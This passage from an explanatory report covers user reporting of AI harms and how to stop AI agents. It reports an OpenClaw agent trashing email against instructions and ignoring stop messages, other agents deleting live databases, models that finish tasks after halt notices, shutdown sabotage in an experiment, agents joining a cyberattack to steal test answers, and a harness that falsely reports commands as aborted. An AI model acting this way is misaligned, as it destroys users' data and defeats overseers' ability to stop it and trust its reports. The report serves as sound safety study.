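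| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |

The medication errors are the most worrying. Doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and tapering instructions that left out necessary detail. Some also reported that the scribe had recorded conditions their patients didn't have.

The group of sleep medicine comments seems to come mostly from one specialist who commented a lot, though it still appeared when the researchers kept at most ten comments per doctor. The group is evidence that the scribe made mistakes in sleep medicine, but not that it made more of them there than elsewhere. The first attempt at grouping also left out 148 comments as "noise", although many were clearly about safety. A hospital that automated this step and read only the groups could miss a serious warning because nobody else had written anything like it.

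A separate survey drew 428 responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other scribes. Some described similar problems, including invented examination findings and wrong vaccination records. Others said their scribe reduced mistakes and needed little editing.

Neither source shows how common the errors were. The 72 medication comments amount to about one per 700 visits, but a doctor can fix a wrong dose without telling anyone. Dai, Huang and colleagues therefore treat the comments as evidence that problems exist, and leave how often they occur to further research.

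### What the hospital did with the comments

The study describes no change to Abridge or new advice to doctors. The researchers analysed old comments as a first step towards software that would spot safety problems as they arise. A doctor who reported a wrong dose in June 2024 might have contributed to a table published the following year.

A smaller project linked comments to action more closely. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers Hyperscribe, an AI tool in Canvas Medical's patient record software. Users left 107 comments between September and December 2025. The project team linked each one to an investigation and recorded the outcome, such as a repair, a question back to the doctor, or an explanation that the tool was working as designed. One repair changed the tool's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders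 from current ones. Investigating every comment is feasible with 107, but a chatbot company with millions would have to combine them first.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen describe a general method for this, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Whoever sets it up must first decide which product the reports are about (the evaluated system), who can send them (the affected population) and who collects and interprets them (the administrator). In the hospital study, these were the scribe, the doctors who used it and the hospital system. The hospital could also have asked for reports from patients, who might notice a made-up illness in their own records.

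Who runs a reporting system affects what they can learn from the reports and what they can do about them. A company that collects reports on its own product knows when it released each update and can repair the fault, but it can also keep damaging reports private. A hospital can't change an AI scribe it has bought, though it can complain to the maker or tell doctors when not to use it. An outside charity or regulator usually has less information, but it can go to the press or to court.

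People then report specific experiences, and the administrator combines the reports as they arrive. If the combined reports reach a certain result, the administrator takes the corresponding action. For example, a hospital could decide in advance that if reports about drugs taken on a schedule become unusually frequent, it will warn all its doctors that day and send the evidence to the scribe's maker. Deciding in advance makes it harder for the hospital to explain the result away when a warning would be embarrassing or expensive.

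Social media informally brought together users' complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use for adding up reports about AI.

### Vaccine reports, bank complaints and AI incidents

The US has long had such a system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run together. Patients can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. A single report doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. The agencies look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

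The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. The customer therefore gets an answer, which VAERS doesn't promise. Academics had found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no new law or enforcement that had come from such patterns. A reporting system for AI could both answer the nurse about her electrode and count her report towards a pattern.

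AI incident databases work more like newspaper archives than like VAERS. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources, and an OECD monitor lists over 17,000 incidents from the news. These databases help show what kinds of things have gone wrong, but they cover every kind of AI, and a wrong dose that a doctor corrected before anyone took it will almost never make the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that such databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harm.

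### Finding a group that is harmed more often

Suppose the hospital suspects its scribe makes more mistakes when a patient has to take a drug at set times. It could compare these patients' share of the reports with their share of all scribe use, a method Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*.

In an invented example, doctors use the scribe in 10,000 sessions and send 100 reports of harmful errors. Timed medication comes up in 10% of the sessions but 30% of the reports. That makes 30 reports from 1,000 sessions, a rate of 3%. The other 9,000 sessions produced 70 reports, a rate of about 0.78%. The report rate is therefore about 3.9 times as high when timed medication is involved:

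(0.30 / 0.10) / (0.70 / 0.90) ≈ 3.9

Some of this difference may arise because doctors who prescribe timed medication check doses more carefully or are more willing to complain. Suppose they report 30% of the harmful errors in their sessions and other doctors report 20%, which makes them 1.5 times as likely to report a given error. Their 30 reports would then represent 100 harmful errors in 1,000 sessions (10%), and the other doctors' 70 reports would represent 350 in 9,000 sessions (3.9%). The true harm rate in their sessions would be about 2.6 times as high, which is the 3.9-fold difference in report rates divided by 1.5.

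The gap would vanish if these doctors were 3.9 times as likely to report an error. The hospital therefore needs to judge whether a difference in reporting that large is plausible, but it doesn't need to know exactly how often doctors report errors.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues compare each group with the average for everyone, including the group itself. In the example, timed medication has three times its expected share of reports. Their general result is:

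relative harm ≥ β / b

Here the group has at least β times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's members suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user.

The hospital can't determine b from the reports alone. It could estimate b by comparing the recordings with the notes for a random sample of sessions and calculating what fraction of the errors doctors had reported.

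### Checking the reports every day

A hospital that wants to find out about wrong doses before the end of the year could check its reports every morning, but if it uses an ordinary statistical test, it will eventually get a false alarm by chance. If the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running it on 20 separate batches of reports gives a 64% chance of at least one. Daily checks on a growing collection include the earlier reports again, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as the checks continue.

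A sequential test avoids this by setting a threshold that allows for repeated checks. One version used by Dai, Gradu and colleagues works like a series of bets. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether timed medication accounts for more than 20% of reports, twice its share of sessions. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report. With a moderate stake, the gambler's money grows by 40% if the report involves timed medication and shrinks by 10% if it doesn't.

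If the true share is 20%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the betting goes on, so the hospital can check the total every day and raise the alarm if it reaches $20. If the true share is 30%, the gambler tends to win and would typically reach $20 after about 110 reports.

A hospital that tests ten groups at once has ten chances of a false alarm. It can make up for this by raising the threshold to $200, which would typically take about 195 reports to reach. Testing more groups requires fairly few extra reports, which helps when nobody knows in advance who is at risk. The researchers' version also adjusts the stake as reports come in.

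They tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With a threshold of twice the expected share, the betting test would have picked out men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Published studies later confirmed that young men were most at risk.

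This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors at the time had to notice first. They also had good figures for how many people had received the vaccine, though they had to estimate the numbers for some combinations of age and sex.

In a second, harder trial, they took real US mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. The harm was rejection despite a healthy level of debt, and they looked for it across 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. With a threshold of 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who complained. The first group it found suffered this harm about 1.7 times as often as average. With a threshold of 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. The researchers suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it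 later, which their method allows.

### People who never report

The people who suffer most may never report anything. If doctors who prescribe timed medication were 2.6 times less likely than others to report an error, instead of 1.5 times more likely, they would send exactly 10% of the reports, and the test would find nothing even though their patients faced 2.6 times the risk.

Low reporting does less damage when it is equally low everywhere. If every doctor reports only one error in 100, the hospital can still compare groups, though collecting enough reports takes longer. The hospital can also make reporting easier for groups that seem to report too little, for example by adding a question about doses to the app after a visit that involved timed medication.

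Some errors are also hard for anyone to notice, so the hospital has to look for them itself. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, found 22 consultations in which one of the scribes left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice and not the diagnosis. A doctor skimming such a note sees nothing wrong. The audit also found invented details, which its authors expect doctors to miss easily because they look plausible, though they did not test this.

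### False reports

An organised group could send false reports to make a product look dangerous. If the hospital had 100 honest reports, 10 of them about timed medication, then 30 false reports about timed medication would raise that share from 10% to 31%. The test would count the excess as real, because it measures who is over-represented and can't detect false reports.

The hospital could prevent much of this by accepting reports only from people who used the scribe, about a visit that took place. Counting each doctor once would limit the influence of any one person, whether a saboteur or a conscientious sleep specialist. But it would discard information, since a doctor who finds 20 wrong doses knows more than a doctor who finds a single error. It may be better to calculate the result both by report and by doctor, and investigate if the two differ a lot.

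A public system for a chatbot can't check identities as easily, so its first response to an alarm should be quick, such as having staff read a random sample of the conversations behind the reports. If an organised campaign caused the alarm, the company loses a few hours, whereas automatically withdrawing the product would give the organisers what they wanted.

### Missing usage data

The hospital in the example knows that timed medication comes up in 10% of sessions. An outside group that collects reports about ChatGPT doesn't know how many people ask it about timed medication, so it can't tell whether 30% of reports is too many.

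Changes in the number of reports over time raise the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how many people use the product, and how often using it causes harm. If reports double while use triples, the product may have become safer.

Their example of this difficulty is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. Software searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described two cases of harm, but the 2025 entries represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000, because a few of them covered many people at once. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, but the much larger rise in estimated cases mostly reflects OpenAI's release of a figure.

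Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, using surveys and other partial sources if necessary. They advise giving no estimate if the plausible range for either is wider than a factor of 100. For chatbots, companies could publish rough shares of use by subject, which would be simpler. This is feasible because Anthropic's researchers already sort conversations by topic, as in their study of disempowerment.

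### Administrators who do nothing

A company can collect reports, find a pattern and ignore it. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't force developers to act, and that a developer running its own reporting system could choose not to disclose what it finds. If the company published the threshold and its planned response in advance, outsiders could at least ask whether it had followed them.

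An independent administrator could avoid this conflict of interest, but it needs funding. UberCheats, a browser extension that let delivery workers check whether Uber had underpaid them, no longer exists. Dai, Raji and colleagues give a more hopeful example, FairFare, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers and has produced statistics that helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. Average figures for many drivers are much harder to dismiss than one driver's complaint that an app underpaid him.

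### Searching Reddit for reports nobody filed

Many people complain about AI to other users and never tell the company. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried to collect these complaints from Reddit. They started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI model picked out posts about harm from AI, summarised each one, and extracted short descriptions of the problems. It then merged similar descriptions in several rounds, arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned every post to one or more of these.

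The filter selected about 575,000 posts. Two researchers checked 50 selected posts and 50 rejected ones. Of the 50 selected posts, 35 were about harm from AI, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 were not. Only one of the 50 rejected posts should have been selected. The filter rejected about five million posts, so that rate would mean it missed about 100,000, though an estimate based on a single post is very rough. The later steps did better, with 93% of the summaries the researchers checked being factual and 89% of the category labels correct.

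Almost half the posts (45%) expressed general frustration with a product, often alongside a more specific harm. The next most common complaints were false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). About 74,000 posts concerned privacy. In one, the writer had seen a junior colleague paste more than 200 customers' records into a chatbot.

The method's main advantage is speed. About 8,500 posts described grief at losing an AI companion. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Both increases showed up in the data within days. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite another study, of the r/ChatGPT forum, in which posts about therapy and companionship increased after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. According to that study, someone watching the forum could have spotted the change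 almost in real time.

Reddit posts are still a poor substitute for reports. Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general public. Their posts often leave out details that engineers need to reproduce a fault. The posts also come without usage figures, so a rise in complaints about a product may only mean that more people are using it. Rowe and colleagues call their method a way of scouting for problems that deserve closer study, and it works well for that. A company that saw a sudden rise in posts about wrong doses could add a question about doses to its own report form the same week.

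### California's reporting portal

Since January 2026, people have also been able to report some AI incidents to the state of California. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a reporting channel for developers and the public. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, anyone can report a "critical safety incident" in confidence through its online portal.

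Few users will have such an incident to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths and injuries that result when someone steals or tampers with a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) or its developer loses control of it. A burn to one patient during surgery caused by a chatbot's advice would almost certainly not count, and neither would a wrong dose in an AI scribe's notes.

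Even events that make headlines may fall below the reporting threshold. In 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a Cal OES official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI says it is far from clear whether the attack triggered reporting duties under California's law or similar laws in New York and Illinois. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

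Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, even those that describe a qualifying incident. The law uses "shall" for the former and "may" for the latter, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. This lets the office ignore obvious nonsense, but it could also ignore a well-founded warning. How California should triage the information it receives was still an open question in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to put the law into practice.

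Cal OES's page about the portal does not give the number of reports received. The agency's first report on incidents reported by the public and developers is due in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025), a news organisation. People can't use public records requests to see what companies and their employees have reported, but the governor and the legislature will receive that information, possibly with trade secrets removed.

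### User reports under the EU's code of practice

In Europe, user reports reach the authorities less directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's accompanying code of practice calls on these companies to monitor their models after release by gathering and analysing relevant data from inside and outside the company, which can include users' reports.

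Mengesha and colleagues note that the code does not specify how to analyse the data. A company could test every week whether any group of users reports more harm than its share of use would predict, or it could count thumbs-down votes once a year. A user's report that reveals a serious problem may therefore lead to an official incident report, but only if the company recognises the pattern.

Serious incident reports go to different authorities depending on the kind of AI system, and nobody has to combine or publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many began with a user's complaint. California and the AI Office could both publish totals such as how many reports came from the public or began with a user, how many an official read, and how many led a company to change something. These totals wouldn't reveal anyone's secrets.

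## An agent that ignored "stop": the OpenClaw inbox deletion

A report to a company or a regulator may take months to change anything, so it can't help someone who needs to stop an agent immediately. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, typed messages from her phone to try to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. The agent kept going until she reached the computer it was running on.

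OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computer and instruct through chat apps. It can run commands on that computer. Yue had given it access to her email and asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Instead, it began moving emails to the trash in bulk. One of its commands included the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for emails already on a list to keep. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots.

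At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while more commands appeared on her screen. She then had to run to her Mac mini to end the process.

It isn't clear how much she lost. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of documented agent failures, says the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But the commands in her screenshots move emails to the trash, from which people can usually recover them for a while. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

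Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to PC Gamer (2026). She had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The agent started deleting although she had told it to wait, and it carried on when she told it to stop. These two failures have different causes and need different remedies.

### The lost instruction to wait

Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the software running the agent replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction to wait, the agent no longer has any record of it.

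This would explain why the problem did not appear in the test inbox. As an example with invented numbers, say the model can read 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once and each email takes 500. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens and never triggers compaction, while a real inbox of 3,000 emails uses 1.5 million and triggers it at least seven times. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the instruction survives seven summaries about 70% of the time.

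Joshi (2026) built a harness called Crewroom, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists 30 decisions that makers of such software face, with a test for each. One of the paper's rules would have helped here. After any number of summaries, the model should still receive standing rules copied from their original source, and the user's typed messages word for word up to a size limit. A developer can test this by running a deliberately careless summariser three times and checking that the rules and messages come through unchanged.

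Yue's instruction was a short typed message, so this rule would probably have preserved it. Joshi also found that the protection can fail when one enormous pasted text uses up the whole size limit, or when the user makes a decision by clicking an option, which the harness doesn't store as typed text.

Even if the instruction survives, the model may not follow it. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request the agent weighs against others. In one of their cases, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. A safer design would let the agent read email but not move it to the trash until the user has approved a list. The harness would then refuse the command regardless of what the summary contained, but each clean-up would take an extra step.

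### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw already had a way to stop the agent, but Yue's messages didn't trigger it. Its documentation at the time, *slash commands*, says that messages containing only a command "bypass queue + model", so the harness acts on them immediately. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before the incident, the user could stop the agent by sending "/stop" or one of six words on its own: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt.

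The harness ignored capitalization but otherwise required an exact match, so "STOP" would have worked but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not. Adding an exclamation mark would probably have spoiled the match too. The developers even tested that "stop please" would not stop the agent. Someone on X told Yue that "stop" alone would have aborted the run, and PC Gamer found it strange that she hadn't tried it. But people in a panic don't choose their words carefully. Workers on Toyota's line don't have this problem because they pull a cord instead of typing a command.

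A message that matches nothing on the list goes to the model like any other. The harness adds it to the conversation or holds it in a queue, and the model reads it the next time the harness calls it, before writing its next step. A stop request sent this way fails if it arrives late, or if the model overlooks it or reads it and carries on. These failures don't affect a stop that the harness enforces.

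The agent may not have received Yue's messages in time. OpenClaw did not feed new messages into a running task by default until the end of April 2026, so hers may have sat in a queue while the deletions continued. If so, a model that followed instructions more reliably would not have helped.

OpenClaw released a longer list of stop phrases on 25 February, two days after Yue's post (OpenClaw, 2026). The code change doesn't mention her, but the new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the harness now ignores punctuation at the end of a phrase. The developers at first kept "do not do that" off the list and tested that it had no effect. They had added it by the release, along with stop words in other languages, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

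By October 2026 the list had grown to 20 English phrases, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. It now includes "halt" but not "wait". Each phrase must still be the whole message, so "don't stop until you've finished" doesn't end the job, but "stop deleting my emails" doesn't match the list either. The harness could instead pause whenever a short message begins with "stop" and ask whether to continue. A mistaken pause would delay the job by a few seconds, which is far less harmful than the loss of an inbox that can follow a missed stop.

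A stop button avoids the guesswork, and OpenClaw's browser panel has one, but a chat app on a phone offers only a text box. Users can also switch OpenClaw to a mode in which any new message aborts the current run and starts another. In that mode, Yue's question at 6:00 would have ended the run, but the agent would then have started a new one to answer her.

Even a message that the harness recognises may not stop everything. "/stop" ends the current run, clears the follow-up messages waiting in that session and stops any agents the run has started. But for a command running in the background, OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent to kill it, which again depends on the model. One of the notes in Yue's screenshots read "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and "stop" might not end a loop like that if it were running in the background.

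The harness also has to check who is sending a stop command. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) listed a flaw that let people without permission trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases, so a stranger who could message the agent might have halted its owner's work. Only the owner needs to be able to stop an agent that tidies her inbox. It is less clear who should be able to stop an agent that acts on other people, because they may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

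### Whether models stop when asked

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models obey a halt notice that does reach them. The agents had the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and then writing a summary. After its first or second command, an agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands.

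In 20 trials, the halt notice appeared at the end of the output from the agent's own command, where a server could put it. In another 20, it was a message in the conversation, which is closer to what Yue sent. In 20 control trials, the agents did the same job without a halt notice. Half the trials in each group used GPT-4o and half used GPT-4o mini.

Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands. He also recorded how many more commands it ran and whether its final message mentioned the halt.

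| Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt | Further commands, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | About 2.5 |
| As a message in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | About 2.5 |

All 20 agents in the control group finished the job, and so did the agents that received a halt notice. Those that noticed it tended to run the remaining commands, write the summary and only then mention that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology. Putting the notice where the model would see it was therefore not enough to make it stop.

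The same models were much more likely to stay off a server if they saw a notice before starting. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. They could evidently understand this kind of notice, and Munirathinam attributes the difference to a tendency to finish a task once it has begun. But the agents he halted had only a few harmless commands left, so the results don't show whether they would have been as likely to finish deleting someone's email.

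GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, so Munirathinam later tested other models. On the same server task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. He then gave six models a task with simulated tools. Gemini stopped in all 20 trials, but the other five together stopped in eight of 100. One of those five, Claude Sonnet 5, is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at stopping. Makers would also have to test the stronger models that have come out since.

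Some models have actively resisted being stopped, rather than just carrying on. Munirathinam cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned partway through a task that their environment was about to shut down. Several sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task, even when explicitly told to allow it, and one did so in up to 97% of trials.

Munirathinam also tried enforcing the halt. The harness searched every tool result for the marker that opens the notice and ended the run when it found one. This stopped all six models in all 120 trials, with no further actions. It raised no false alarms in 60 trials without a halt. When the models decided whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials (23%) and took 195 further actions in total.

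As Munirathinam says, the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the program ends the loop. The tools were also simulated, so the test doesn't show what happens to a real command that is already running. And anyone could halt an agent that reads email by sending it a message containing the marker, so a user's stop should come through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

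### What a stop has to guarantee

Joshi says that after a harness accepts a stop, it should not start any tool or send any request to the model. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can break this rule. If the model asks for five deletions in one reply and the user stops it after the second, the harness has to check again before the third. It also has to cancel any pending retry.

When the user stops the agent, the harness must withdraw any approval requests that are still open. Otherwise she might see an old request on her phone and tap "Allow", which would run the step she had just prevented. Helper agents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work, must stop too. If three helpers are each clearing a folder and only the main agent stops, the helpers will keep going.

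After a stop, the harness must give the model an accurate account of what happened. Suppose the stop closes a request to delete 50 newsletters, and the harness reports this to the model as a refusal by the user. When the user later asks the model to finish tidying, it may avoid the newsletters, although the user never objected to deleting them. If the harness reports nothing, the model has no record of whether the deletion happened. Joshi recommends different messages for an action that never started, one that started but didn't finish, and one that nobody refused.

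Crewroom passed Joshi's tests for the first three guarantees but failed the one for accurate reporting. Joshi used a mode that runs a single task from the command line and pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the harness immediately recorded "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took full effect.

A false "stopped" misleads the user in the same way as the false receipt that ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks. If Yue had seen "aborted" on her phone, she might not have run to her computer. The harness could avoid this by ending the command and every process the command started, and showing "stopping" until it confirms that nothing is still running.

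A stop also has to remain in effect after a restart. Since September 2026, OpenClaw has resumed some interrupted tasks when it restarts, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). This is convenient after a power cut, but Joshi warns that a harness can treat a deliberate stop as a crash and resume work the user had ended. Killing the process, as Yue did, leaves the harness little chance to record that the stop was deliberate, so it would be safer for the harness to ask the user before resuming any task that deletes data.

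Joshi's list is more useful as a set of tests than as evidence about other products, because it comes mainly from one developer's harness. Joshi also graded that harness against the 30 items on the checklist. Eleven held, 14 did not, and Joshi left five untested. Faults in stopping can be rare and hard to reproduce. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found out why.

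### What a delay costs

The damage before a stop takes effect depends on how fast the agent works and how long it keeps going:

emails deleted = deletions per second × (seconds to react + seconds until the stop works)

Suppose an agent deletes four emails a second. If its user takes 30 seconds to notice and send a stop command, and the command takes another 20 seconds to work, she loses 4 × (30 + 20) = 200 emails. These numbers are invented, and Yue's delay was longer, since her first and last messages were more than two minutes apart.

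| Change to the design | Emails deleted | Emails lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| The stop works in 1 second | 124 | 124 |
| The agent can delete only 10 emails a minute | About 8 | About 8 |
| Deleted emails go to a recoverable bin | 200 | 0, if she restores them in time |

A faster stop has limited benefit because most of the delay comes from the user. Even an instant stop would leave 120 emails deleted. A faster stop is still worth having because it limits damage of any kind, without anyone having to predict what the agent will get wrong.

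The rate limit saves far more in this example, but it slows down the work the user wants. Clearing 3,000 emails takes under 13 minutes at four a second and five hours at ten a minute. The user might let it run overnight, but then nobody would be watching, and the agent could delete 4,800 emails in eight hours. A better limit might be a pause after the first 20 deletions, so that the user can check them before the agent continues at full speed.

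The bin protects even a user who is asleep, as long as she notices before it empties and the agent can't empty or bypass it. In one case described by Wang and colleagues, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's temporary files. It deleted a whole section of the disk with a command that skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. In another, the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. No stop button can prevent that if the user needs 30 seconds to react, so the backups have to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

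Some actions can't be undone by restoring items from a bin. An email the agent has sent is already in someone else's inbox. The harness can hold outgoing messages before releasing them, but the hold has to be longer than the user's reaction time plus the stop delay. In the example, the stop takes effect after 50 seconds, so a 60-second hold would let her cancel all 200 messages. The stop would also have to discard the held messages, or they would go out ten seconds later.

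### Controls short of a shutdown

Yue wanted the agent to keep reading her inbox and making suggestions without deleting anything, so she didn't need to shut it down. Wang and colleagues argue that users often lack controls for anything between letting an agent run and switching it off. They studied 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents able to count under more than one kind. Four of the 12 concern stopping or repairing what a system does.

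| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of which the agent worked largely on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

Yue's case is among the 42 failed attempts to stop an agent or hand over to a person. The study does not separately count cases where users could only leave the system fully running or shut it down. It includes them in the 81 incidents of insufficient control, about 12% of the total, along with cases where people had no way to stop the system or it broke instructions they had given in advance.

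Largely autonomous agents account for 35% of all the incidents but 90% of those in which nobody had enough time to step in, which is the most lopsided result. This makes sense, because such an agent can finish several actions before anyone looks. But Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates. The databases depend on what people publicise, and the more autonomous agents are also mostly the more recent ones. The search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study.

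People who regained control often had to do it from outside the product. In Germany, an Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the police eventually went into his flat and unplugged it. Companies also used blunt remedies, as when Figma switched off a whole design feature that kept producing copies of Apple's weather app.

Some agents now offer finer control. In GitHub's Copilot for the command line, a user can press Esc to refuse one tool while the agent carries on without it, or Ctrl+C for a hard stop, according to GitHub's *cancel and roll back*. This works for someone at the keyboard when the agent asks permission. On a phone, an email agent could show a "stop deleting" button beside "stop everything". If the user pressed "stop deleting", the harness would block every command that moves or deletes mail but let the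 agent go on reading. A user who wasn't yet sure anything was wrong could press that button without losing the rest of the work.

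## Approving and interrupting a coding agent: Claude Code

Summer Yue had only a chat box on her phone, but programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are usually at a keyboard and can watch it work. They can approve or reject certain actions when it prompts them, and they can interrupt it at any time. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so users must rely more on noticing problems themselves.

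### Answering a prompt and pressing Esc

Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose a programmer asks it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and it proposes a command that would delete several branches from her team's shared server. If she meant only the copies on her own computer, she can refuse when prompted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mistake, in which an agent at the company misread an instruction and deleted branches from a server.

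She could also have asked for a plan first. In plan mode, Claude Code studies the project and writes a proposal, and normally does not edit the source files until she approves it.

A user can interrupt Claude Code by pressing Esc, which cancels the action in progress and makes the agent wait, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. She can also type a correction without pressing Esc, but the agent reads it only after its current actions finish. If one command is deleting 14 branches, the agent may not read the correction "only the local ones" until all 14 have been deleted.

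Some of the shortcuts are better for redirecting the agent than for stopping it. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that Ctrl+Enter sends a waiting message immediately and, if possible, moves a running command to the background, where the command continues. Esc also sends any waiting messages, so the agent may start working again straight away. A user who wants everything to stop has to know this and stop background commands from a separate list.

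### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used these controls between late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

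Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who has watched an agent for hundreds of hours should have a better idea of when to intervene.

But the same numbers could arise without anyone watching more closely. A user in Manual mode can object by refusing a prompt. Users who turn prompts off have to interrupt instead, so some refusals would become interruptions. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

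Longer turns could have the same effect. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns only about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate per turn from 5% to 9%. Counting interruptions per minute and following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

The reasons for interrupting also matter. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons it found:

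| Why people interrupted | Share |
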